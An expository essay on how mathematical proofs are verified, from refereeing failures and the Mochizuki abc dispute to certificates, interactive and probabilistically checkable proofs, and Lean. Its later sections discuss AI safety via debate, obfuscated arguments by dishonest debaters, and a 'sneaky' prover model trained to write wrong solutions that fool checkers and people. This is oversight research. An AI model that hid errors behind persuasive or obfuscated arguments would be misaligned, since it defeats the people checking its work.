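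Granville and Kannan Soundararajan asked for details of two of the lemmas. The authors replied that one was proving difficult but that they expected to sort it out soon. Granville and Soundararajan then developed the method further and found that it gave infinitely many pairs of primes no more than 16 apart. This was so close to the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, that they became suspicious. They traced their steps back to the difficult lemma and found a counterexample, which showed that the lemma failed in high dimensions, although it held in low ones.

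No journal had refereed this proof yet, but the experts had read it much as a referee would, concentrating on the new part and trusting the lemmas that looked standard. They were right to trust the plan, since Goldston, Yildirim and János Pintz eventually found a correct version. Later work based on it showed that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246.

In the early 2000s, Daniel Biss published several papers in homotopy theory, a branch of topology, including one in the *Annals of Mathematics*, which has a reputation for tough refereeing. That paper's main result had seemed feasible to experts, but a mistake in Proposition 4.5 invalidated it. Two other leading journals published papers of his with similar mistakes. In 2017 a fourth journal retracted one of his papers from 2002, on the grounds that its definitions were ambiguous and most of its results false. Granville remarks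 that in the more abstract fields, definitions and the simplest arguments often get the least scrutiny.

Nikolai Mnev, who found the mistakes, first told Biss and other experts privately, expecting a quick correction or retraction. Four years later, worried that others would build on the work, he posted his objections online. Until then, an outsider who looked up the paper in the *Annals* would have had little chance of learning that specialists knew of a problem.

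A good reputation can also reduce checking. Vladimir Voevodsky, an eminent geometer who discovered that some of his joint work was wrong, said that a technical argument by a trusted author "is hardly ever checked in detail" if it resembles correct ones. He took 15 years to acknowledge the mistake after a colleague pointed it out, because he wanted to understand where his intuition had failed.

Journals also turn down correct and important papers. The London Mathematical Society rejected the paper in which Louis Mordell proved a now-famous theorem about the rational points on elliptic curves, and the Cambridge Philosophical Society then accepted it. Granville presumes the subject was out of fashion. So a rejection may reflect the referees' interests, and it is weak evidence that a proof is wrong unless they named a faulty step.

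### What a detection rate would tell an outsider

Granville's cases show how errors get past referees, but not how often. Medical journals have measured this by planting errors in a manuscript and counting how many each referee finds. This gives a true detection rate because the editors know what errors there were to find, which they never do with an ordinary submission.

The rate at which medical referees catch planted errors would be a poor estimate for mathematics. A referee of a clinical trial judges the design and the statistics but usually has to trust that the doctors did what they reported. The referee of a proof has the whole argument on the page, which should make errors easier to catch. But a false step on page 140 of a proof was convincing enough to get past its author, while an editor who plants an error has to choose one that a competent referee would recognise. Referees may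 also stop listing faults once they have enough to recommend rejection, so their reports can understate how many they noticed. The experiments are better evidence for the more general claim that a referee's silence about a step does not mean the referee checked it.

Even an exact detection rate would not show how many published papers are wrong, because that also depends on what authors submit. Suppose a share *b* of submitted papers has a fatal flaw, referees catch a share *d* of the flawed ones, and the journal publishes everything else. Then

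share of published papers with a fatal flaw = *b*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *bd*)

| Flawed papers that referees catch | Flawed among published, if 10% of submissions are flawed | Flawed among published, if 50% are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 41% |
| 50% | 5% | 33% |
| 90% | 1% | 9% |

The percentages are only illustrative, but they show why the same refereeing can justify more confidence in one paper than in another. A routine extension of known results probably belongs in the middle column. A claimed solution to a famous problem that many able people have failed to solve may belong in the right-hand column, and a reader should want much better evidence for it than one journal's acceptance.

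Matthew Inglis, Keith Weber, Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos and colleagues showed mathematicians short proofs and found that they disagreed about whether a proof was valid. This challenges the assumption, made throughout the discussion above, that experts who look at the same step would agree about it. Because the proofs were short, length and fatigue are unlikely to explain the disagreement. The mathematicians may be applying different standards for what an author can leave out, just as Easwaran's set theorist and number theorist want different amounts of detail. Two referees can therefore read equally carefully and still send the editor opposite verdicts.

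### AI systems as error-finders

Mathematicians have also begun to use AI systems to look for errors. On 20 November 2026 a 940-page manuscript by the Italian mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo became public. It claimed to prove a generalisation of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Masullo had worked on it for 12 years without help from AI. According to SBS's *30년 '리만 가설' 연구한 수학자도 "체념"…AI가 바꿔버린 증명의 세계*, a Korean news report, someone reported a problem in the proof about eight hours after the manuscript became public, reportedly after using several AI models to find it. It is not yet clear whether Masullo can repair the proof.

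Any referee would need far more than eight hours to read 940 pages. But Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Masullo had shared his work with other mathematicians months earlier, and that he had not finished writing it up when an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out the same day.

A single success is not enough to estimate how often the systems detect errors or how often they flag correct proofs. False alarms matter because even a careless author gets most steps right. Suppose one step in a 1,000-step proof is wrong, and an AI system has a 70 per cent chance of flagging it but also flags 1 per cent of the correct steps. On average, it will flag about ten correct steps and 0.7 wrong ones, so only about one flag in 15 will identify a real error.

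A specialist could still find such a system very useful, since looking at eleven steps takes much less time than looking at a thousand. An outsider would learn little from hearing that an AI system had found problems in the proof, because at this rate it would find about ten in a perfect proof of the same length. A report that names a step is more useful than a general verdict or a finding of no errors, because a specialist can look at the step and confirm or dismiss the objection. Confirming that a proof has no errors would require checking all of it.

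### Twelve referees and the Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler suggested that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the one greengrocers use to stack oranges, which fills π/√18 of it, or about 74 per cent. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, completed with his student Samuel Ferguson, that consisted of about 250 pages of text and some three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The text reduces a question about infinitely many arrangements to a finite but very large collection of inequalities and optimisation problems, which the programs deal with.

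The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned the proof to a panel of twelve referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth. In 2003, after years of work, Fejes Tóth reported that the panel was 99 per cent certain the proof was correct. The referees could not certify all the computer calculations and did not expect to get any further. The journal published the proof in 2005.

The referees had tried to do more than referees usually do, and the usual shortcuts helped them little. An expert can skip a familiar lemma because similar lemmas have held up before, or because a mistake would be easy to fix. Nobody had such experience with thousands of new inequalities, and a single false one might have left room for a denser packing. To check the calculations properly, the panel would have needed to write its own programs and recalculate everything, much as Volkov did for the electron.

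The figure of 99 per cent was a judgement, since the panel had no record of similar proofs from which to calculate it. It also applied only to the proof, and few people doubted the conjecture itself. But outsiders could learn more from the report than from acceptance alone, because they could see that the remaining doubt lay in the computations. Hales eventually removed that doubt with a formal proof. Biss's paper appeared in the same journal, presumably without any such reservation from its referees, and its main result failed. Readers who knew only the journal could not have told which paper was safer to rely on.

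### The abc conjecture after publication

The referees of Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture recommended a paper that many other experts think has a hole in it. The conjecture is about positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* that have no common factor and satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. Multiply together the different primes that divide the three numbers, using each prime once, and call the result the radical. In 3 + 125 = 128, the numbers are 3, 5³ and 2⁷, so the radical is 3 × 5 × 2 = 30. Here *c* is larger than the radical, at about 30 to the power 1.43. The conjecture says that this is rare:

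for every ε > 0, only finitely many triples satisfy *c* > (radical)^(1 + ε)

Mochizuki, of Kyoto University, was already highly respected when he posted four papers in 2012 claiming to prove the abc conjecture. The papers ran to about 500 pages and introduced what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). He did not try to relate his new concepts to standard ones, and when experts asked for a more conventional explanation, he told them to study the papers from first principles. As Granville points out, this left the journal with no independent experts to ask. The people best qualified to judge the work would have had to interrupt their own research to learn the theory.

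*Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020) recounts that many mathematicians at first assumed the proof was sound because of Mochizuki's reputation. Workshops in 2015 and 2016, which he declined to attend, did not make the proof clear to them. Meanwhile, Vesselin Dimitrov deduced a more usable version of the main result and found counterexamples, so the original result was false. Mochizuki slightly weakened one claim to avoid them. Long proofs often need small corrections, but this one was so small that people wondered whether the new version might have counterexamples too.

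Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture depends on Corollary 3.12, an inequality he derives from Theorem 3.11 in the third paper. In 2018 Peter Scholze of Bonn and Jakob Stix of Frankfurt went to Kyoto to discuss this step, which they could not follow. After the visit, they reported that "small modifications will not rescue the proof strategy". Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified the theory and that their objections applied only to the simplified version.

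The journal *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences* nevertheless accepted the papers in 2020. Mochizuki works at that institute and is the journal's editor-in-chief. The other editors said he had recused himself from the decision. They had not rushed it. Asahi Shimbun's *間違い見つけたら1.4億円 「未来からやって来た数学理論」の正体* puts the time between the announcement and publication at eight and a half years. But when they accepted the papers, the editors had known of the objection to a specific step for well over a year, and the acceptance did not show outsiders how the referees had answered it.

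Scholze and Stix object to the way the theory compares sizes. The theory uses several copies of the real number line, with rules for matching each copy to the others. They found that the rules conflict, because a size carried from copy to copy and back to the start becomes a different number. A correction factor of the order of ℓ², where ℓ is a prime number used in the construction, would remove the conflict but make the inequality too weak to prove the conjecture. Mochizuki agrees that this problem arises for anyone who works within a single system of addition and multiplication, but he holds that his own argument avoids it by moving between different systems.

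Mochizuki has not changed his position. In June 2022, he wrote to Stix to propose new discussions (*Invitation to reopen dialogue concerning IUT*, 2022). In *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025), he treats the objections as mathematical misunderstandings.

Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, disagrees with both sides. Mochizuki's theory (IUT) relies on the existence of many different "arithmetic holomorphic structures", and Joshi says that without a clear proof that they exist, nobody can complete the proof of Theorem 3.11, let alone Corollary 3.12. He credits Scholze and Stix with recognising this but says they were wrong to argue that many such structures cannot exist. He claims that his own papers define the structures precisely and exhibit many of them. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reports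 that a large part of the field regards the abc conjecture as still open and IUT as flawed, and that hardly any experts will now comment.

The most detailed outside examination so far comes from Project LANA, which mathematicians from ZEN University in Japan, Utrecht University and the University of Alberta announced in March 2026. Its members want to express the theory in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs (ZEN University, *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA for Computer-Assisted Verification*, 2026). They had been working at full scale since September 2024 and were in contact with Mochizuki.

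Project LANA published an interim report on 17 July 2026, which ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) summarises. Many members still could not see how Corollary 3.12 in Mochizuki's papers follows from Theorem 3.11. The papers calculate the size of a certain object in two ways and treat the calculations as "tautologically equivalent" without clearly explaining why. They also do not clearly explain why one of several possible outputs of an algorithm should be the same as the data its input determines. The project has suspended judgement on whether Mochizuki has proved the abc conjecture, because its members cannot yet tell whether the proof has a gap or they have not understood it deeply enough.

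Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University who describes his view as a non-expert's, draws a firmer conclusion in *Various and Sundry* (Woit, 2026). He says that the project found a precise gap where Scholze and Stix had reported one, and that the refereeing therefore failed. Wolfgang Keller, a reader of his blog, quotes the project's report to object that its diagnosis is different. The project agrees that the matching rules conflict in the way Scholze and Stix describe, but reads Mochizuki's argument as not needing those rules. On this reading, the argument compares sizes within a single system and depends on a different compatibility condition. The project calls this condition "not manifestly false" but says it has no proof of it.

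Keller's distinction matters for whether someone might yet complete the proof. If Scholze and Stix are right about the strategy, it cannot work without a major new idea. If the project has understood the strategy correctly, someone only has to prove the missing condition, although nobody knows how hard that would be or whether the condition is true. The distinction matters much less for the published papers. By Easwaran's standard this gap is not harmless, because specialists spent years on the argument, could ask its author questions, and still could not fill it. So Woit seems right that the journal published an incomplete proof, unless the missing explanation exists and nobody has managed to communicate it.

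Asahi Shimbun reports that anyone who proves the theory wrong can win $1 million. If nobody claims the prize, that will be little evidence that the proof is right. A critic can refute a false statement with a counterexample, as Dimitrov did, but has nothing to refute when the problem is a missing explanation. The abc conjecture may well be true, in which case it has no counterexample, even if the proof is incomplete.

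The dispute has at least become more specific since 2012, when experts could say only that they did not understand the papers. By 2026 they can name the condition they need someone to prove. Mochizuki has also started to use Lean, which *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) presents as a means of communication as well as verification. The paper includes skeletal code for the disputed step. A complete version would have to spell out why the two calculations are equivalent, so others could examine the reason without first accepting that it is obvious.

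## Arguments that can be tested without reading every step

Experts spent years on Mochizuki's papers because they had no quicker way to find out whether the argument worked. For some claims, an author can supply a certificate, which is extra data that makes an answer much easier to check than to find.

In his *Théorie des nombres*, Édouard Lucas reported calculations indicating that 2⁶⁷ − 1 and 2⁸⁹ − 1 were composite. His method could show that a number was composite without revealing its factors, so readers had to repeat a long calculation or trust his result. He was right about 2⁶⁷ − 1, but R. E. Powers showed in 1911 that 2⁸⁹ − 1 is prime.

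Frank Cole of Columbia University removed the need to trust Lucas about 2⁶⁷ − 1. Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, first sifted the numbers up to sixteen million for a factor and found none. He then tried to write 2⁶⁷ − 1 as a difference of two squares, because *x*² − *y*² equals (*x* + *y*)(*x* − *y*). Known facts about the factors ruled out almost every candidate for *x*, and he arrived at

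2⁶⁷ − 1 = 381,015,982,504² − 380,822,274,783² = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

According to the Mathematical Association of America, Cole presented this result to a meeting in New York without saying a word. He worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1, multiplied the two factors, and got the same number. In 1911 he told the mathematician E. T. Bell that finding the factors had taken "three years of Sundays".

Anyone can repeat the multiplication by hand in a few minutes without trusting Cole, so the certificate is transferable in Easwaran's sense. But it proves only that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite. Showing that the factorisation is complete takes more work, because both factors must be proved prime.

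### Freivalds' test

Readers can sometimes test an answer cheaply even when the author supplies nothing extra. Rūsiņš Freivalds published such a test in 1977. Suppose someone claims that the product of two matrices A and B, which are square tables of numbers with *n* rows and *n* columns, is the matrix C. The standard way to work out the product takes *n* multiplications for each of its *n*² entries, or *n*³ altogether. Freivalds' test has four steps:

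1. Toss a coin *n* times and write the results as a column *r* of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by *r*.
3. Multiply A by the result. This gives AB*r*, although nobody has worked out AB.
4. Multiply C by *r*, and reject C if the answer differs from AB*r*.

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes *n*² multiplications, and one test does this three times, so it takes 3*n*². For matrices with 1,000 rows, that is three million multiplications instead of a billion.

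For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The true product has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the author's claimed product C has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 13). If the coins give *r* = (0, 1), then B*r* is (0, 3), AB*r* is (6, 12) and C*r* is (6, 13), so the reader rejects C. If they give *r* = (1, 0), AB*r* and C*r* are both (4, 10), so the reader misses the error. Of the four possible columns, only (0, 1) and (1, 1) expose the error.

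Raskhodnikova (2022), in *Randomness in Computing*, explains why a wrong product never does better than this. If C is wrong, then AB − C has an entry that is not zero. Suppose it is in row 3 and column 7, and toss every coin except the seventh. Whether the two sides agree in row 3 now depends only on the seventh coin, and at most one of its two values can make them agree. A wrong product therefore passes with a probability of at most one half, wherever the error is and however small. A correct product always passes. Twenty tests with fresh coin tosses all miss a wrong product with a probability of at most

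(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

which is less than one in a million. With 1,000 rows, the twenty tests take 60 million multiplications, still only 6 per cent of the work of multiplying the matrices.

The reader should toss the coins after the author has committed to C, because an author who knew all twenty columns in advance could easily construct a wrong product that passed every test. As with the Miller–Rabin test, a published record of successful tests does not give other readers the same assurance.

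Later versions need fewer tests or fewer random choices. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes one that picks a single random number *r* and fills the column with its powers *r*, *r*², *r*³ and so on. *Maverick* (2026) uses the test to check language-model computations that a user has had someone else's computer run. It draws the column's entries from a large set of numbers instead of just 0 and 1, so the chance that a wrong product passes a single test is at most one divided by the size of the set. The test saves no time when the computation is only a matrix times a single column, because running it takes about as long as repeating the multiplication.

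### A proof of 200 terabytes

Some claims seem to have no short certificate. A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether the positive whole numbers can each be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that this can be done for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for 1 to 7,825.

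For 7,824, the colouring itself is the proof, and a computer can check it in a second. A proof for 7,825 has to show that all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings fail. The team's programs split the problem into a million cases and refuted each one, which took about 35,000 processor-hours. The resulting proof filled almost 200 terabytes. This was too much to share, so the team published a 68-gigabyte file that describes how the cases divide up and lets other people regenerate the proof.

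Regenerating the proof takes about 13,000 processor-hours and checking it another 16,000, so a reader with a computer cluster saves only about a sixth of the original effort. But only the checking program has to be right, and its job is much simpler than that of the programs that searched for the proof. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) rechecked the result with a formally verified program. Regenerating the proof took 508 processor-days, and checking all the cases took 2,608, about five times as long. The result still depends on a correct translation of the original problem into the computer's terms, but Heule and colleagues' translation program has only 19 lines, which a person can read.

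People can also follow the last step of the proof. The number 7,825 belongs to these two triples:

- 5180² + 5865² = 7825²
- 625² + 7800² = 7825²

A two-colouring of the positive whole numbers up to some limit is valid if no three of them with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. Every valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 gives 5,180 and 5,865 one colour and 625 and 7,800 the other. Neither colour is then available for 7,825, because 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825². The reader can confirm both sums with a calculator, but must rely on the computer for the claim that every valid colouring has this pattern. Heule and colleagues describe such proofs as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view, and do not know whether a shorter proof exists.

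### Why reading a sample fails

Checking a few lines at random is unlikely to find an isolated error in an ordinary proof. If one line of a 1,000-line proof is wrong, a random sample of ten lines will include it only 1 per cent of the time, and a reader would have to check 950 lines to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Random checking works in Freivalds' test because a single wrong entry makes at least half of the possible tests fail.

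| Share of possible checks that reveal the error | Chance that ten random checks find it |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (one wrong line in 1,000) | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 50% (the least Freivalds' test guarantees) | 99.9% |

Ten checks are enough if the author can present the argument so that any error shows up in half the places a reader might look.

### Questioning the author

An author who has to answer unpredictable questions finds it hard to confine an error to one place. In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff developed this idea into interactive proofs. *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* defines an interactive proof as one in which some way of answering the reader's questions always convinces the reader of a true claim, while every way of answering has at most a negligible probability of convincing the reader of a false one.

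Suppose someone claims that two balls have different colours, but the reader is colour-blind and cannot tell them apart. The reader holds the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again, and asks whether he swapped them. The other person can always tell if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same. Someone guessing would be right twenty times in a row less than once in a million attempts, so twenty correct answers can convince the reader that the colours differ, even though he cannot see the difference.

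Mathematical versions often rely on polynomials, because two different polynomials of degree *d* have equal values at no more than *d* points. For example, two different straight lines cross at most once. Suppose a dishonest author claims that the sum of 2*xy* + *x* + 3*y* over the four ways of setting *x* and *y* to 0 or 1 is 12. The four values are 0, 1, 3 and 6, so the correct sum is 10.

1. The reader asks the author to add up over *y* only and to give the result as a formula in *x*. The right formula is 4*x* + 3. Its values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 are 3 and 7, which add up to 10, so sending it would expose the lie. The author sends 6*x* + 3 instead, because its values are 3 and 9, which add up to 12.
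2. The reader picks a random value for *x*, say 57. The author's formula gives 345, so the author now has to defend the claim that 2*xy* + *x* + 3*y* adds up to 345 when *x* is 57 and *y* is 0 or 1.
3. The reader works out the two values, 57 and 174. They add up to 231, so the author was wrong.

The false formula agrees with the right one only at *x* = 0. If the reader chooses *x* from a million numbers, the author gets away with this lie once in a million times. The method is pointless for a sum of four terms, but a sum over 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, or about 10³⁰. The reader then needs only 100 rounds of questions and one evaluation of the polynomial at the end. In each round, an author who is defending a false claim almost always has to make another one. (In practice, both sides work with remainders after division by a large prime, which stops the numbers from growing.)

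Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed how powerful this kind of questioning is. Adi Shamir then extended their method to every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an extremely long time. The reader's work stays manageable, but the author may need an impossible amount of computing power to answer correctly.

An interactive proof convinces only the questioner, because later readers of the transcript cannot tell whether the author knew the questions in advance.

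### How the PCP theorem spreads an error

A document cannot respond to new questions, but its author can write down the answers to every question a reader might ask. Probabilistically checkable proofs (PCPs) work roughly like this. Sudan explains in *Probabilistic Verification of Proofs* that, under the PCP theorem of the early 1990s, a checker who chooses positions at random needs to read only a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is. Every valid theorem has a proof that the checker always accepts. If the claim is invalid, the checker rejects any supposed proof with at least some fixed probability, and repeating the check can bring that probability as close to certainty as the reader likes.

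Reading a few bits of a proof can reveal one bad line in a million, but only if the proof is written in the right format, as Sudan (2009) stresses in *Probabilistically checkable proofs*.

A proof in a formal language can be stored as a string of bits, and the rules of the language then become a long list of small checks on those bits. Suppose each check requires certain bits to add up to an even number or to an odd number. (Real rules also involve products of bits, which need a second table like the one below.) The reader tosses a coin for each check and adds together all the checks that come up heads. If every check holds, the total is even or odd as expected, but if any check fails, the total is wrong half the time, for the same reason that Freivalds' test works.

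The combined check may involve bits from all over the proof, but the reader wants to look at only a few. So the author publishes a table showing whether each possible selection of bits adds up to an even or an odd number. The reader works out which selection the combined check needs and looks up its entry. Each bit of the proof belongs to half of all the selections, so changing a single bit changes half the table.

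A dishonest author might invent a table that does not correspond to any string of bits. To check, the reader picks two selections of bits at random and looks up the entry for each, then the entry for the bits that are in exactly one of them. Bits in both selections cancel out, so the first two entries should add up to the third. A table that nearly always passes this test must agree almost everywhere with a genuine one. The author might still have altered the entry the reader needs, so the reader calculates it from two others, each at a random position. One round of this simplified test takes five lookups, whatever the length of the proof.

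For a proof of just 300 bits, the table would have 2³⁰⁰ entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The full theorem uses polynomials to spread errors much more compactly, so its rewritten proofs are only moderately longer than the originals. A computer can do the rewriting.

But the computer needs a completely formal proof. It cannot encode a remark that some step is straightforward, because there is no rule for checking such a remark. Someone must first fill every gap of the kind Fallis described, and a program can then usually check every line directly, so mathematicians have little reason to sample. Sampling is more useful when the full check would take a lot of computing, as when a client pays someone else to run an enormous computation.

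The theorem has other limits. The author must finalize the text before the reader chooses where to look, and the reader must know that the formal statement matches the claim. A failed check shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the faulty line in the original proof, so it gives little help to an author who wants to repair it.

### Letting an opponent choose where to look

Most long arguments are not formal, and a reader who could question the author might not know what to ask. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggest having another expert do the questioning. They propose that two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge who knows less than either of them. Each system wins only by persuading the judge, so each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

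Suppose the debaters disagree about the total of a million numbers, and the judge can add up only ten numbers at a time. One debater states a total and breaks it into ten subtotals, each covering 100,000 numbers. The judge checks that the subtotals add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong, and the opponent, who has done all the sums, points it out. The debater then splits that subtotal into ten, and so on. After six rounds, the judge has done six short sums, and the debaters disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up. If the judge had chosen the subtotals at random, the chance of reaching one misreported number would have been one in a million.

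Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time could settle the same very large class of problems as in Shamir's result. They were cautious about what this meant in practice. Their only experiment was a basic test on images of handwritten digits, and debate in ordinary language was still a proposal. They also warned that training the debaters could be unsafe, even if the resulting systems were safe.

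The original framework makes the strong assumption that debaters are perfect, since an honest debater might have to carry out an exponential number of steps, which no real system could do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side can always win with a polynomial number of steps, even when the dishonest side uses exponentially many. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* raises a further difficulty. An AI system may have a short argument that another AI system could judge, but the version with steps small enough for a person may be too long for any system to write out. The debaters can then explore only one path through it, as in the example with a million numbers, and somebody has to know which path leads to the error.

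### When nobody can find the error

In *Debate update*, a post from December 2020, Barnes and Christiano describe debates they had run with human debaters and judges. They fixed several weaknesses in the rules but could not fix one, which they called the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates the problem with prime numbers, and Cole's number, 2⁶⁷ − 1, is a good example. Suppose that in 1900 a dishonest debater claims it is prime. A composite number has a factor no larger than its square root, here about 12.1 billion. The debater divides the numbers up to 12.1 billion into 1,000 blocks of about 12 million each and claims separately that each block contains no factor. The opponent knows from Lucas's method that the number is composite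 and therefore that at least one of these claims is false. But finding the false claim means finding a factor, which took Cole three years of Sundays. (The factor is in the sixteenth block.) An opponent who guesses has one chance in 1,000 of choosing the right block, and must then guess again within it. The dishonest debater may not know where the factor is either.

A modern computer can factor 2⁶⁷ − 1 almost instantly, so a debater today would use a number with hundreds of digits. A judge who understood Lucas's method could also rely on it and ignore the thousand claims. The problem is worse when the judge cannot follow the opponent's reason for thinking the conclusion false.

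Both of the obvious rules for the judge fail. If opponents lose whenever they can't identify the error, dishonest debaters can win with obfuscated arguments. If opponents can win just by insisting that an error exists somewhere, they can defeat any long argument, including a correct one. Scholze and Stix were in a better position with Mochizuki's proof because they could name the step they thought failed.

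In their 2025 approach, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras change the opponent's task. The debater who breaks up the problem is the prover, and the opponent is the estimator. The estimator gives each claim a probability of being true and does not have to say which one is false. The prover can then pick one claim and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. Both debaters can gain or lose points in every round.

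In the example, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9 per cent. This implies that about one claim is false, so the judge has no reason to accept them all. Only the estimate for the false claim is badly wrong, and the prover would have to find that claim to show the error, but neither it nor the estimator can. If the prover chooses a claim at random, it will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1 percentage points. It can obfuscate again by breaking that claim into 1,000 more, but in the paper's idealised analysis the estimator's probability will then be off by at most one in a million.

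This works only if the two debaters have comparable computing power, because a much stronger prover might find the factor. The judge must also be able to assess the simplest claims correctly, and training must produce debaters that play well. The guarantee for honest provers also requires the argument to be stable, meaning that slight changes in the probabilities of its claims do not change its conclusion much.

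Stability is a demanding requirement for mathematics because every step in a correct 1,000-step proof may be essential. If the estimator cannot check the steps and gives each a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, multiplying those chances gives the whole proof only 37 per cent. The prover gains almost nothing by objecting that each estimate is 0.1 per cent too low. To win, it needs a more stable argument, perhaps with several independent routes to the conclusion or intermediate results that the estimator can confirm, but such an argument may not exist. The protocol therefore does more to stop dishonest provers from winning by obfuscation than to help honest ones win with long, fragile proofs.

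All these guarantees depend on judges responding to an argument's content. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that judges cannot be relied on to do this. Its instructions for generating debates fix the evidence, claims and conclusion of each turn and let only the style vary. If judges still change their verdicts, the fault is in the judging, and a better protocol for choosing the disputed claim would not correct it.

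### Training the author to write checkable solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to make the arguments themselves easier to check. They worked with language models that solved grade-school mathematics problems, and found that training only for correct answers could make the written solutions harder to follow. To counter this, they trained models in three roles over repeated rounds:

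- A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct.
- A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept.
- A "sneaky" prover learned to write incorrect solutions that would fool the verifier.

As training went on, the helpful prover solved more problems correctly and the verifier became harder to fool. The researchers then gave solutions to people who had limited time to check them. People became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as its training progressed, even though it had trained against a small model rather than people. They became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions.

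So the same training process produced one author whose work was easier to judge and another whose errors were harder to spot. A reader who does not know which of them wrote a solution cannot take its clarity as a sign that it is right. Suppose half of all solutions are wrong and readers accept 90 per cent of the correct ones. If they also accept 20 per cent of the wrong ones, an accepted solution has an 82 per cent chance of being right. If a sneaky author raises that 20 per cent to 50 per cent, the chance falls to 64 per cent.

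Sitaker's layout for long division offers more protection, because a dishonest author who uses it still has to write down an obviously wrong sum. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded whatever persuaded the verifier, without requiring such a layout, and the sneaky prover's success with human readers shows that persuasive solutions can still hide errors. Their experiment is also early and used problems that most adults could solve given enough time, so it is weak evidence about arguments that would take an expert weeks to check.

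## Checking every step by machine

A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A persuasive style can mislead a hurried reader, but it does not affect the program's result. The author has to supply a formal proof, which spells out every step in a language the program can read. Most of the proofs discussed below are in Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura began developing in 2013.

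Here is a complete Lean proof, a variant of an example in *Lean (proof assistant)*:

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

The letters *p* and *q* stand for any two statements, and ∧ means "and". The first line claims that if *p* and *q* are both true, then *q* and *p* are both true. The second line is the proof. Lean treats a proof of an "if … then" claim as a recipe for turning any proof of the "if" part into a proof of the "then" part. The kernel, the small program inside Lean that accepts or rejects proofs, works through the recipe like this:

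1. The words `fun h` introduce a proof of *p* ∧ *q* and name it `h`. The kernel takes `h` as given and has to work out what the rest of the line proves.
2. Since `h` proves *p* ∧ *q*, `h.right` proves the part on the right, which is *q*.
3. In the same way, `h.left` proves *p*.
4. `And.intro` joins two proofs into a proof of both statements, in the order it receives them. Here it receives a proof of *q* and then a proof of *p*, so the result proves *q* ∧ *p*.
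5. The whole line therefore turns a proof of *p* ∧ *q* into a proof of *q* ∧ *p*. The kernel compares this with the claim in the first line, finds that they match, and accepts the theorem.

If the author had written `And.intro h.left h.right`, step 4 would have produced a proof of *p* ∧ *q*. The kernel would have rejected the proof because *p* ∧ *q* does not match *q* ∧ *p*. In longer proofs the comparison is harder, because the kernel may have to unfold definitions or do arithmetic to check whether two different-looking expressions reduce to the same expression.

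The author could also have had Lean search for a proof. Replacing the second line with the command `by grind` starts an automatic search, which passes any proof it finds to the kernel. The search program is far more complicated than the kernel and may well contain bugs, but the kernel should reject any invalid proof, whether it comes from the search, a mathematician or an AI model. In slides titled *Lean*, de Moura tells his audience that they don't need to trust him or his automation, only "the small kernel."

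A formal proof is therefore a certificate, like Cole's two factors. In an MIT lecture that Subramanian (2026) wrote up as *Lecture 14*, Cameron Freer describes Lean in these terms, as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. According to MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*, the core of one checker for Lean has just over 1,000 lines of code, or over 5,000 with the modules it uses. A programmer could read that much code, though most people would not want to.

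### What the reader still has to trust

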